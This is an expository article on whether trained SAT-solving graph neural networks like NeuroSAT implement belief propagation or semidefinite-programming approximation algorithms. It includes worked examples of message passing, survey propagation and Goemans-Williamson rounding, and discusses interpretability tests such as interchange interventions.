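# Identifying which classical approximation algorithm a trained neural network implements

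## What would it mean for a trained network to implement a known algorithm?

Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take true/false values that make the formula true. Computer scientists have designed many procedures for it and, more recently, trained neural networks on it. A prominent example is NeuroSAT, which Selsam and colleagues introduced in 2018. It learned from formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Training, rather than a programmer, produced its procedure for solving formulas, in the form of a large set of numerical weights.

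Researchers have since found resemblances between NeuroSAT and two classical algorithms. One is belief propagation, which estimates how often each variable is true among the solutions. The other is semidefinite programming, which replaces true/false values with vectors and optimises those. People use "implements" for claims of very different strength, so whether a resemblance justifies the word depends on which claim is meant.

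### Formulas and their graphs

A literal is a variable, such as $x_1$, or its negation, $\neg x_1$. A clause joins literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) joins clauses with "and", so every clause has to come out true. Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, give an example with three variables, where $\lor$ stands for "or" and $\land$ for "and":

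$$(\neg x_1 \lor x_2) \land (x_2 \lor \neg x_3) \land (x_1 \lor x_3)$$

Three of the eight assignments satisfy it. If $x_2$ is true, the first two clauses hold, and the last clause holds if $x_1$ or $x_3$ is true. If $x_2$ is false, the first two clauses force $x_1$ and $x_3$ to be false, and then the last clause fails. So $x_2$ is true in every solution.

Adding a fourth clause, $\neg x_2$, makes the formula unsatisfiable, but setting all three variables to true still satisfies three of the four clauses, and no assignment does better. Finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible is called MaxSAT, the optimisation version of SAT. Solving MaxSAT also solves SAT, because the formula is satisfiable exactly when the best assignment satisfies every clause. But when every clause has at most two literals, SAT has fast exact algorithms, whereas MaxSAT remains NP-hard, as Hůla,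 Mojžíšek and Janota (2024) note in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the instance's size, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

A neural network needs the formula in some numerical form, and a graph is a natural one. The literal-clause graph of the three-clause example has six nodes for the literals (each variable and its negation) and three for the clauses. An edge joins each literal to each clause that contains it. The node for $x_2$ therefore has two edges, to the first and second clauses, while $\neg x_2$ has none. No edge joins a literal to its negation, so a network that works on this graph needs some other connection between them to represent that they are opposites.

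A graph neural network keeps a vector, the embedding, at every node and updates it by message passing. In the general form that Mojžíšek and colleagues give, node $v$ replaces its vector $h_v$ at step $t$ by

$$h_v^{t+1} = \text{UPDATE}\big(h_v^{t},\ \text{AGGREGATE}(\{h_u^{t} : u \in N(v)\})\big)$$

where $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. AGGREGATE combines the neighbours' vectors in a way that ignores their order, often by summing them, and UPDATE merges the result with what the node already held. Training sets the weights inside these functions. On a literal-clause graph, one message-passing round updates the clauses from their literals and then the literals from their clauses. In the example, the first clause collects vectors from $\neg x_1$ and $x_2$, the second from $x_2$ and $\neg x_3$, and $x_2$ then collects from both clauses. But $x_2$ has to be true only because of all three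 clauses together, and information about the last clause can reach it only by way of $x_1$, $x_3$ and their negations. That takes a few rounds.

A recurrent network like NeuroSAT applies the same functions at every round, with separate ones for literals and clauses. It can therefore use one set of weights to run on a formula of any size for any number of rounds, like a loop in a program, so it makes sense to ask which algorithm the loop carries out.

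### Why the network has to approximate

A complete solver either finds a satisfying assignment or proves that none exists. It typically uses a systematic search with backtracking, which can take exponentially long on hard formulas. An incomplete solver looks for good assignments but cannot prove that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

This trade-off also applies to a trained message-passing network. Each round takes an amount of arithmetic roughly proportional to the size of the graph. If the number of rounds grows at most polynomially with the size of the formula, the whole run takes polynomial time, and unless P = NP (that is, unless SAT has a polynomial-time exact algorithm), every such procedure gets some formulas wrong. The best that training can find within that limit is a procedure that is usually right on formulas like those in the training set. Hůla and colleagues point out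 that, in an extreme case, the training formulas may be so skewed that the network only needs to pick up superficial features of the graph. Such a network would not be solving formulas in any interesting sense, and anyone who claims to have found an algorithm inside a network has to rule out this possibility.

Strictly, an approximation algorithm is a fast procedure for an optimisation problem with a proven bound on how far its answer can fall short of the best one. The standard example here is the semidefinite method for MaxSAT with at most two literals per clause, which has an approximation ratio of about 0.878. If the best assignment satisfies 1,000 clauses, the method's random rounding step yields one that satisfies at least 878 on average. People also use the term more loosely for methods such as belief propagation, which give useful estimates without a guarantee on general formulas.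 A trained network comes without such a proof, so the question about NeuroSAT is whether it runs the same steps as a known method. Even if it does, the method's guarantee does not automatically apply, since the network may run the steps inexactly.

### The same answers by different steps

In *Position*, a paper on generative AI, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that turns inputs into outputs. They argue that the field has prioritized scale and neglected the question of which algorithms its models learn. They think answering it could lead to training that needs fewer examples and to architectures designed with particular algorithms in mind. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (2024) makes a related argument based on interpretability, reliability and safety.

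Eberle and colleagues place this kind of explanation within the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes (the computational level), the steps and representations it uses (the algorithmic level), and what physically carries out those steps (the implementation level). A claim that NeuroSAT implements belief propagation belongs to the algorithmic level. NeuroSAT's accuracy is evidence only about what it computes.

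*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) shows that networks can perform the same task almost equally well using different algorithms. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, or look for duplicates, since ten numbers drawn from ten values with no repeats must include them all. Sun and Toneva coded six procedures by hand as Transformers (the architecture behind language models), four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each with different architectures and weights. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so one could hardly distinguish sorting from counting by accuracy alone. Sun and Toneva also compared the networks' internal vectors, using a score that is high when two groups of networks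 have interchangeable representations, up to a linear transformation. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones.

Those networks had a known algorithm because someone put it there. A trained network may not have one, and training may not produce the same algorithm every time. Earlier work had reverse-engineered a procedure called the Clock from networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that other procedures, including one called the Pizza, are also common in such networks, and that a single network sometimes runs several copies in parallel. A finding about one trained copy of NeuroSAT may therefore not apply to a copy trained with different settings.

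How specifically we describe the algorithm also matters. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the example of stochastic gradient descent, which is a broad family of learning algorithms. Adam has a particular schedule of updates, and an actual run of Adam also has a fixed learning rate. Similarly, "the network optimises some continuous version of MaxSAT" is a much less specific claim than "the network takes gradient steps on the semidefinite objective", and evidence for the first may not settle whether the second is true.

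### Four strengths of claim

The weakest meaning of "a network implements algorithm A" is that its architecture could run A. A capacity result proves that some setting of the weights does this, usually by constructing those weights. Sun and Toneva's sorting networks are an example, built with RASP, a small language for programming Transformers by hand. Eberle and colleagues remark that RASP concerns what could be built. Such a proof doesn't show which weights training finds. If we replaced a sorting network's weights with random numbers, its outputs would be useless, but the capacity result would still hold.

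A behavioural match is a claim about the trained network itself. Its outputs, its errors or its progress over time agree with A's. To establish it, one runs both on the same inputs and compares them, if possible round by round, for instance by counting the clauses that each leaves unsatisfied. Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence, because every correct solver gives those. Shared mistakes are worth more, since mistakes depend on the method. Hůla and colleagues put their own result at this level when they write of "several similarities between the empirical behavior" of the trained network and the two classical algorithms. But two systems can behave alike and differ inside: the counting networks answer as the sorting networks do and never put the list in order. (Capacity and behaviour are not strictly nested, either. A network with too few rounds to run A could still agree with A on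 an easy test set.)

A representational match requires that A's intermediate quantities can be read from the network's embeddings. For belief propagation, one such quantity is the marginal, the share of satisfying assignments in which a variable is true. In the three-variable example, the exact marginals are 1 for $x_2$ and two thirds for $x_1$ and $x_3$. Researchers usually test for a match with a probe, a small model trained to predict the quantity from the embeddings. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute a quantity such as a sorted list from the raw input by itself, so its success would not show that the network computes it.

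Eberle and colleagues looked for such a match in the language model Llama-3.1 by asking it whether a given route through a set of connected rooms was valid. The candidates were breadth-first search, which explores all nearby rooms before moving further out, and depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before trying another. At each layer, they took the two rooms with the most similar vectors as the model's current step, then compared the sequence of steps with every order in which either algorithm could visit the rooms. On average, only 18% of the steps matched breadth-first search in sequence, and 24% matched depth-first search. A model with roughly nine times as many parameters matched no better. This counts against a simple match, but the test assumes that one layer corresponds to one step of search. It could miss a match if the model spreads a step over several layers or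 does several steps at once.

A network can contain every intermediate result of an algorithm without implementing that algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that take four inputs in two pairs and answer yes if both pairs match internally or if neither does. The first circuit checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. The second computes the answer from all four inputs at once and also records whether the left pair matches, in a variable that nothing else uses. An observer can recover both intermediate results of the first circuit from the second, by reading the left result directly and comparing it with the answer to work out the right one. But overwriting the left result with its opposite flips the answer only in the first circuit.

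A causal match rules out this case. It requires that changing the quantities inside the network changes the output as it would in A. The standard test is the interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input in which both pairs match, so that the answer is yes, and on a second in which the left pair differs. The experimenter then copies the part of the network's activity that supposedly holds "left pair matches" from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the network implements the stepwise algorithm, the answer should become no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches what the algorithm would give. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task passes the test for the stepwise algorithm, but only after a rotation of the space of activations, because single neurons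 did not line up with the algorithm's variables.

That rotation is harmless enough, but the mapping between network and algorithm needs some limit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without one, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched with any algorithm for it. In their experiments, flexible mappings scored 100% on a language task even with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only once the model had finished training. Requiring linear mappings therefore restores most of the test's power to rule out false matches, but it may miss quantities that a network encodes non-linearly.

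Passing the interchange test does not show that an algorithm is the only one that fits a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms with different intermediate steps, and both passed the interchange test perfectly, through 159 different mappings in all. The number of rival explanations fell when networks were trained on several logical functions at once. Harder tasks may therefore leave fewer rivals, but the study did not establish this, and the number of rivals rose steeply with network size.

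A trained network is unlikely to match a textbook algorithm exactly. Patching the algorithm to reproduce each of the network's deviations would improve the fit, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler description may still be the better explanation if it predicts more. They expect a good computational explanation to help predict behaviour on inputs beyond those already observed. For a SAT network, one could fit the mapping on small formulas and then check whether the same interventions have the predicted effect on larger ones.

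## How do belief propagation and semidefinite programming attack a satisfiability problem?

Trying every assignment is impractical for a large formula because each extra variable doubles the number of assignments. Belief propagation and semidefinite programming avoid this search by replacing true/false values with quantities that can change gradually (probabilities in belief propagation, vectors in semidefinite programming). Both repeatedly adjust each variable's quantity using those of the variables that share a clause with it, then convert the results back to true/false values. A recurrent graph neural network works in roughly the same way, so both algorithms are plausible candidates for what it learns.

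### Belief propagation on a formula without loops

Belief propagation (BP) is a general method for estimating probabilities on a graph. Engineers use it, for example, to decode error-correcting codes. On a satisfiable formula, BP treats all solutions as equally likely and estimates each variable's marginal. The graph has one node per variable and one per clause, with an edge wherever a variable appears in a clause, negated or not.

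Each edge carries one message in each direction. In the version that Braunstein, Mézard and Zecchina (2005) give in *Survey propagation*, the message $\mu_{i\to a}(x_i)$ from variable $i$ to clause $a$ is the estimated probability that the variable would take the value $x_i$ if clause $a$ were absent. The message $\mu_{a\to i}(x_i)$ in the other direction is the estimated probability that clause $a$ holds, given that the variable has the value $x_i$. The update rules are

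$$\mu_{i\to a}(x_i) \propto \prod_{b\in V(i)\setminus a}\mu_{b\to i}(x_i)$$

$$\mu_{a\to i}(x_i) = \sum_{x_j:\,j\in V(a)\setminus i} f_a(x_a)\prod_{j\in V(a)\setminus i}\mu_{j\to a}(x_j)$$

Here $V(i)$ is the set of clauses containing variable $i$, $V(a)$ is the set of variables in clause $a$, and $f_a$ is 1 if the values satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. The sign $\propto$ means that one rescales the results for true and false so that they add up to 1. BP starts from arbitrary messages and applies the rules until the messages stop changing. The estimated marginal then combines the messages from all the variable's clauses:

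$$p_i(x_i) \propto \prod_{a\in V(i)}\mu_{a\to i}(x_i)$$

The sum in the second rule simplifies because only one combination of values makes a clause false. If $x_i$ satisfies the clause, the message is 1. Otherwise it is $1-\delta_{a\to i}$, where $\delta_{a\to i}$ is the estimated probability that all the other literals in the clause are false. So each clause needs to send only one number to each of its variables.

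The formula $(x_1 \lor x_2)\land(\neg x_2\lor x_3)$ has four solutions. If $x_2$ is true, $x_3$ must be true and $x_1$ is free. If $x_2$ is false, $x_1$ must be true and $x_3$ is free. Over the four solutions, the marginal probabilities of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ being true are 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4.

BP finds these numbers without listing the solutions. Since $x_1$ appears only in the first clause, its message to that clause is 1/2 for each value. The first clause's message to $x_2$ is 1 for true, because the clause then holds whatever $x_1$ is, and 1/2 for false, because the clause then depends on $x_1$. Likewise, the second clause's message to $x_2$ is 1/2 for true and 1 for false. Multiplying the two messages gives 1/2 for both values, so the marginal of $x_2$ is 1/2.

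To get the marginal of $x_1$, we need the message from $x_2$ to the first clause. This message excludes what the first clause sent to $x_2$, so it uses only the second clause's values, 1/2 for true and 1 for false, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. These are correct because the second clause alone has three solutions, and $x_2$ is true in one of them. The first clause's message to $x_1$ is then 1 for true and 1/3 for false, which gives a marginal of $1/(1+1/3)=3/4$. The calculation for $x_3$ is symmetric.

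A variable's message to a clause has to exclude that clause's own influence. If $x_2$ sent the first clause its full marginal of 1/2, which already includes the first clause's influence, the result for $x_1$ would incorrectly be 2/3. Kuck, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) call this double counting in *Belief Propagation Neural Networks* and note that standard graph neural networks do not avoid it.

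The graph of this formula is a tree, meaning it has no loops. Braunstein and colleagues prove that on any satisfiable formula with such a graph, the messages converge to the same values from every starting point and the marginals are exact. The final messages also give the exact number of solutions.

### What goes wrong with loops

The update rules multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the branches of the graph that meet at a node are independent of each other. They are independent in a tree because they connect only at that node. A loop connects two branches by another route, so they may be dependent.

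The three-clause formula from the previous section, $(\neg x_1\lor x_2)\land(x_2\lor\neg x_3)\land(x_1\lor x_3)$, has a graph that is a single loop through all three variables. The exact marginal is 1 for $x_2$ and 2/3 for each of the others. BP's messages converge on this graph, but the resulting marginals are about 0.92 for $x_2$ and 0.64 for $x_1$ and $x_3$.

The first clause requires $x_2$ to be true whenever $x_1$ is true, and the second requires it whenever $x_3$ is true. BP assigns a probability of about 0.70 to $x_1$ being true and the same to $x_3$. It treats these events as independent, so it assigns a probability of about $0.30^2\approx0.09$ to both variables being false, which the third clause rules out. BP therefore gives some weight to "$x_2$ is false" even though $x_2$ is true in every solution.

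These estimates are still good enough to pick the right value for $x_2$. On larger formulas, the messages may never converge. A common remedy is damping, in which each update moves a message only part of the way to its new value. Even so, Kuck and colleagues say convergence is very difficult to achieve on the satisfiability formulas they used for counting solutions.

### Turning marginals into an assignment

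*NSNet* (2022), which presents a neural network modeled on BP, points out that the obvious way to get an assignment, setting each variable to its more likely value, can fail even when the marginals are exact. For instance, the formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$ holds when exactly one of its two variables is true. Both marginals are 1/2, which doesn't show that the variables have to differ.

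Decimation deals with this by fixing variables gradually:

1. Run BP and find the variable whose marginal is closest to 0 or 1.
2. Fix that variable to its more likely value.
3. Delete every clause that the value satisfies, and delete the variable's false literals from the remaining clauses.
4. Run BP again on the smaller formula.

In the two-variable example, the first choice is arbitrary. Setting $x_1$ to true removes the first clause and reduces the second to $\neg x_2$, so the next run gives $x_2$ a marginal of 0. In the three-clause example, fixing $x_2$ to true removes the first two clauses. The remaining clause, $x_1\lor x_3$, has no loop, so BP is exact from then on.

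With exact marginals, decimation would always succeed on a satisfiable formula. As Maneva, Mossel and Wainwright (2007) explain in *A New Look at Survey Propagation and its Generalizations*, a value with a nonzero marginal appears in at least one solution, so fixing it cannot make the formula unsatisfiable. With estimated marginals, decimation can fix a value that appears in no remaining solution, and the basic procedure never revisits a choice. In the version that Hůla and colleagues describe, decimation continues only while some marginal is extreme enough, and then a local search, which flips one variable at a time, handles the remaining variables.

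### Why belief propagation fails near the threshold

Researchers often test these methods on random formulas with three variables in every clause. The difficulty depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables. Almost all large formulas are satisfiable below a ratio of about 4.27 and unsatisfiable above it. Maneva and colleagues report that decimation with BP finds solutions up to a ratio of about 3.9. Above that, the messages usually fail to converge, although most formulas still have solutions.

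Braunstein and colleagues attribute the problem to the arrangement of the solutions. Short loops matter less, because large random formulas have few of them and the variables of a typical clause are far apart in the graph once we remove the clause. Calculations from statistical physics suggest that at low ratios, one can get from almost any solution to any other by changing a few variables at a time. At higher ratios, the solutions break up into many clusters, and moving between clusters means changing a sizeable fraction of the variables at once. Within a cluster, some variables are frozen, meaning that they have the same value in all its solutions.

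This makes distant variables dependent on each other, because the value of one frozen variable helps identify which cluster the solution is in, and so helps predict the other frozen variables. Suppose half of the solutions lie in a cluster where a hundred variables are all true, and the other half in a cluster where they are all false. Each of the hundred marginals is then 1/2, which is accurate but useless, because no solution has some of these variables true and others false.

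The cluster picture comes largely from non-rigorous methods. Maneva and colleagues report that others have proved that clusters exist at some ratios below the threshold when clauses have eight or more variables. Those proofs do not cover clauses with three variables, which most of the experiments used.

### Survey propagation and the undecided value

Survey propagation modifies BP for formulas whose solutions form clusters. It gives each variable a third possible value, "undecided", alongside true and false. A single assignment can then summarise a whole cluster, with true or false for each frozen variable and undecided for the others.

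The messages are about warnings. In a given cluster, clause $a$ issues a warning to variable $i$ if all its other literals are frozen at false, so that only variable $i$ can satisfy it. The message $\eta_{a\to i}$ estimates the fraction of clusters in which this happens. To compute it, the algorithm looks at each other variable $j$ in clause $a$ and at the warnings that $j$ receives from its remaining clauses. Let $S$ be those clauses that $j$ satisfies with the same value as it satisfies $a$, and $U$ those that it satisfies with the opposite value. Braunstein and colleagues use three weights:

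$$\Pi^{u}_{j\to a}=\Big[1-\prod_{b\in U}(1-\eta_{b\to j})\Big]\prod_{b\in S}(1-\eta_{b\to j})$$

$$\Pi^{s}_{j\to a}=\Big[1-\prod_{b\in S}(1-\eta_{b\to j})\Big]\prod_{b\in U}(1-\eta_{b\to j})$$

$$\Pi^{*}_{j\to a}=\prod_{b\in S\cup U}(1-\eta_{b\to j})$$

The weight $\Pi^u$ is for the case in which other clauses force $j$ to the value that doesn't satisfy $a$. The weight $\Pi^s$ is for the case in which they force it to the value that does, and $\Pi^*$ is for the case in which there are no warnings and $j$ stays undecided. Contradictory warnings get no weight. Dividing $\Pi^u$ by the sum of the three weights gives $q_j$, the chance that variable $j$ fails the clause. The new message is the product of these chances over all the other variables in the clause:

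$$\eta_{a\to i}=\prod_{j\in V(a)\setminus i}q_j$$

Survey propagation differs from BP in the bracket of $\Pi^u$, which requires at least one warning. A variable that appears in no other clause has a probability of 1/2 of failing clause $a$ in BP, but zero in survey propagation, because nothing forces it. On $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_2\lor x_3)$, where no variable is frozen, survey propagation therefore leaves all three variables undecided, while BP gives them probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 3/4 of being true.

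Maneva and colleagues proved that survey propagation is a form of BP run on assignments that may contain undecided values. They also connected the two algorithms through a continuous family by multiplying the product in the bracket of $\Pi^u$ by a number $\rho$, which ranges from 0 for ordinary BP to 1 for survey propagation. So the claim that a network behaves like belief propagation could refer to any algorithm in this family, and these algorithms give quite different numbers on the same formula.

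Combined with decimation, survey propagation gets much closer to the threshold. Braunstein and colleagues ran it on 50 random formulas with 100,000 variables each and 4.24 clauses per variable. It solved 22% of the formulas when they fixed 4% of the remaining variables after each run, and all 50 when they fixed 0.125%. With more clauses per variable it often failed, and we can't tell from a failure whether the formula had a solution.

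It is less clear why the method works so well. Maneva and colleagues define the core of a solution as, roughly, what remains after repeatedly marking as undecided every variable that no clause forces. Their experiments with three-variable clauses suggest that solutions usually end up with every variable undecided, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the messages count clusters with frozen variables. They also found that the best values of $\rho$ were close to 1 but not necessarily equal to it.

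### Writing MaxSAT in terms of vectors

BP's marginals make sense only if a formula has solutions. Semidefinite programming (SDP) starts from the number of clauses an assignment satisfies, so it also applies to unsatisfiable formulas. The simplest case is MAX-2-SAT, where each clause has at most two literals.

Hůla and colleagues set out the standard construction. Each variable $x_i$ gets a number $y_i$ that is either $-1$ or $1$, and one extra number $y_0$, also $-1$ or $1$, represents "true". The variable $x_i$ counts as true if $y_i=y_0$. The product $y_0y_i$ is then 1 if $x_i$ is true and $-1$ if it is false, so the value of a one-literal clause is

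$$v(x_i)=\frac{1+y_0y_i}{2},\qquad v(\neg x_i)=\frac{1-y_0y_i}{2}$$

A clause with two literals fails only if both are false. Its value is therefore 1 minus the product of the two "false" expressions:

$$v(x_i\lor x_j)=1-\frac{1-y_0y_i}{2}\cdot\frac{1-y_0y_j}{2}=\frac{3+y_0y_i+y_0y_j-y_iy_j}{4}$$

The last step uses $y_0^2=1$. If a literal is negated, its $y$ changes sign. Summing the clause values gives the number of satisfied clauses, written entirely in products of pairs. Without the extra number $y_0$, some terms would contain a single $y_i$.

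Maximising this sum over values of $-1$ and $1$ is still NP-hard. The relaxation replaces each number with a unit vector $\mathbf y_i$, and each product with an inner product $\langle\mathbf y_i,\mathbf y_j\rangle$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The vector $\mathbf y_0$ is the truth vector. We can collect the inner products in a matrix $Y$ and the coefficients of the formula in a matrix $W$. Apart from a constant, the problem becomes

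$$\text{maximise }\operatorname{Tr}(WY)\quad\text{subject to } Y_{ii}=1 \text{ for all } i,\quad Y\succeq0$$

The trace $\operatorname{Tr}(WY)$ sums the inner products, weighted by their coefficients. The condition $Y\succeq0$ ($Y$ is positive semidefinite) guarantees that the entries of $Y$ are inner products of some set of vectors. This problem is convex, so every local optimum is a global one, and standard solvers can approximate the optimum to any accuracy in polynomial time. A true/false assignment corresponds to the special case where all vectors lie along one line, so the relaxed optimum is never below the true optimum.

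Consider the three clauses $x_1\lor x_2$, $\neg x_1$ and $\neg x_2$. The sum of their values simplifies to

$$\frac74-\frac14\big(y_0y_1+y_0y_2+y_1y_2\big)$$

With values of $-1$ and $1$, the three products cannot all be $-1$, because three numbers with two possible values cannot all differ. The lowest possible sum in the brackets is therefore $-1$, which gives an optimum of 2 satisfied clauses. The sum can be lower with unit vectors. The squared length of $\mathbf y_0+\mathbf y_1+\mathbf y_2$ equals 3 plus twice the sum of the three inner products, and it cannot be negative, so the sum is at least $-3/2$. Three vectors in a plane at 120 degrees to each other reach this bound, so the relaxed optimum is $7/4+3/8=2.125$.

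The relaxed optimum of 2.125 is less than 3, so no assignment satisfies all three clauses. But a relaxed optimum that reaches the number of clauses doesn't prove that a formula is satisfiable. Hůla and colleagues say that a formula is satisfiable if the objective reaches the number of clauses, which is right for values of $-1$ and $1$, where no clause contributes more than 1. With vectors, however, the clause $x_1\lor x_2$ contributes 1.125 if $\mathbf y_1$ and $\mathbf y_2$ lie 60 degrees to either side of the truth vector. If we add seven such clauses, each with two new variables, to the three above, the relaxed optimum becomes $2.125+7\times1.125=10$. This equals the number of clauses, although the formula is still unsatisfiable. To confirm that a formula is satisfiable, one has to extract an assignment and check it.

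Hůla and colleagues write that on satisfiable formulas the objective drives the vectors into two well-separated clusters, one near the truth vector and one opposite it. This may be typical of formulas with many constraints, but it does not hold for the single clause $x_1\lor x_2$, where the best vectors are 120 degrees apart even though both variables round to true.

### Rounding and the 0.878 guarantee

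The simplest way to recover truth values is to use the sign of $\langle\mathbf y_0,\mathbf y_i\rangle$. A variable is true if its vector is within 90 degrees of the truth vector and false otherwise. In the three-clause example, both inner products are $-1/2$, so both variables become false. This satisfies two of the three clauses, which is optimal.

Sign rounding can fail, however. For the formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\neg x_1\lor\neg x_2)$, the terms with $\mathbf y_0$ cancel, and the objective depends only on the angle between $\mathbf y_1$ and $\mathbf y_2$. The optimum puts them in opposite directions, but both may be perpendicular to the truth vector $\mathbf y_0$, which leaves the signs undefined. The alternative is to pick a random plane through the origin (a hyperplane, in higher dimensions) and set a variable to true if its vector falls on the same side as $\mathbf y_0$. Any such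 plane separates two opposite vectors, so the two variables get different values and both clauses are satisfied. The angle between the vectors in the SDP solution shows how the variables are related, which the marginals for this formula did not.

Goemans and Williamson (1995), in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, proved that this random rounding has an approximation ratio of at least 0.87856. The argument works term by term. We can write the value of a two-literal clause as

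$$\frac12\left[\frac{1+\langle\mathbf y_0,\mathbf y_i\rangle}{2}+\frac{1+\langle\mathbf y_0,\mathbf y_j\rangle}{2}+\frac{1-\langle\mathbf y_i,\mathbf y_j\rangle}{2}\right]$$

Take the last term, and let $\theta$ be the angle between its two vectors in radians. Before rounding, the term equals $(1-\cos\theta)/2$. After rounding, it is 1 if the plane separates the vectors and 0 if it doesn't. A random plane separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, so that is the term's average value. Lecture notes from Princeton University give the inequality that completes the argument:

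$$\frac{2\theta}{\pi(1-\cos\theta)}\ge0.878\quad\text{for every }\theta\in[0,\pi]$$

Rounding therefore preserves at least 87.8% of the term on average, with the lowest ratio when the angle between the two vectors is about 134 degrees. Replacing one of the two vectors with its opposite gives the same bound for the other terms. Summing the terms shows that the average number of satisfied clauses is at least 0.878 times the relaxed optimum, which is at least as large as the true optimum.

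Random rounding can do better than its guarantee. In the three-clause example, every plane separates one of the three vectors from the other two, so rounding always satisfies two clauses, the most that any assignment can satisfy.

For MAX-2-SAT, an earlier method based on linear programming has a ratio of 3/4, according to another set of notes from Princeton University. The semidefinite programming method also applies to the maximum cut problem (MAX-CUT), which asks how to split the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. According to the same notes, no polynomial-time algorithm can beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio for MAX-CUT if the unique games conjecture is true, a hypothesis about computational hardness that not all experts believe.

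The guarantee for MAX-2-SAT doesn't carry over directly to the formulas used with NeuroSAT, which also contain longer clauses. For a clause with three literals, expanding the value function produces a term with four $y$'s multiplied together, which is not an inner product of two vectors. Similar relaxations exist for longer clauses, but according to Hůla and colleagues, the solver needs a much stricter convergence threshold to give good approximations.

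### Moving the vectors directly

General SDP solvers work on the whole matrix $Y$, which requires much more computation as the number of variables grows. The Burer-Monteiro method instead stores the vectors themselves, each with a chosen number of dimensions $p$, and moves them to improve the objective. Their inner products always form a positive semidefinite matrix, so the method satisfies that condition automatically.

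One way to move the vectors is gradient ascent. The objective is a weighted sum of inner products, so its gradient with respect to $\mathbf y_i$ is a weighted sum of the other vectors. With step size $s$, an update has the form

$$\mathbf y_i\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf y_i+s\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij}\mathbf y_j}{\big\|\mathbf y_i+s\sum_{j\neq i}W_{ij}\mathbf y_j\big\|}$$

The division brings the vector back to length 1. The coefficient $W_{ij}$ can be nonzero only if variables $i$ and $j$ share a clause, or if $j$ is 0, the index of the truth vector. Each variable therefore uses only the truth vector and the vectors of its neighbours, so the update is a round of message passing.

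The gradient of $v(x_i\lor x_j)$ with respect to $\mathbf y_i$ is $\tfrac14(\mathbf y_0-\mathbf y_j)$. If $x_j$ is true, so that $\mathbf y_j=\mathbf y_0$, the gradient is zero and the clause has no effect on $x_i$. If $x_j$ is false, so that $\mathbf y_j=-\mathbf y_0$, the clause pulls $\mathbf y_i$ towards the truth vector with its full strength, $\tfrac12\mathbf y_0$. In BP, $\delta_{a\to i}$ for the same clause is the estimated probability that $x_j$ is false, so it also rises from zero to its maximum between these two cases. Both algorithms push a variable to satisfy a clause to the extent that the rest of the clause doesn't satisfy it, so a trained network that does the same could resemble either of them.

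BP and gradient ascent still differ in how they treat the node receiving a message. In BP, a variable removes a clause's own influence before replying to it, because BP combines messages as if they were independent evidence. Gradient ascent improves an objective instead, so each variable can send the same vector to all its clauses.

Wang, Chang and Kolter (2017), in *The Mixing method*, avoid choosing a step size by moving one vector at a time directly to its best position given all the others. In the three-clause example, the method places $\mathbf y_1$ exactly opposite $\mathbf y_0+\mathbf y_2$, and then $\mathbf y_2$ opposite $\mathbf y_0+\mathbf y_1$. Suppose the truth vector is at 0 degrees and $\mathbf y_2$ starts at 90. The first round moves $\mathbf y_1$ to 225 degrees and $\mathbf y_2$ to 112.5, which brings the objective to 2.118, against an optimum of 2.125. The second round moves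 them to about 236 and 118, close to the optimal 240 and 120. Wang and colleagues report that the method was 10 to 100 times faster on benchmark MAX-CUT problems than other solvers at their default precision.

### How many dimensions are enough

Moving the vectors directly has a cost, because the problem is no longer convex in the vectors and the method could get stuck. With $p=1$, each vector is just $-1$ or $1$, and we are back at the original NP-hard problem. In our three-clause example, two dimensions are enough to reach the relaxed optimum. In general, a bound due to Barvinok and Pataki says that an SDP of this kind with $m$ constraints has an optimal solution of some rank $r$ with

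$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2}\le m$$

The rank is the number of dimensions the vectors span. A formula with 40 variables has 41 vectors, including the truth vector, and each must have length 1, so $m=41$. Since $8\times9/2=36$ is less than 41 and $9\times10/2=45$ is more, an optimal solution exists with rank 8 or less. Hůla and colleagues' simplified version of NeuroSAT uses 16-dimensional embeddings, which are large enough to represent an optimal solution to a MAX-2-SAT relaxation of that size.

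Gradient steps may not find a solution even when there is room for one. *The non-convex Burer-Monteiro approach works on smooth semidefinite programs* (2016), by Boumal, Voroninski and Bandeira, shows that if $p(p+1)/2>m$, then for almost all objectives every point that passes the usual first- and second-order tests for a local optimum is a global optimum. The constraints must also be well behaved, as unit-length constraints are. For 40 variables, nine dimensions satisfy the inequality and 16 satisfy it easily.

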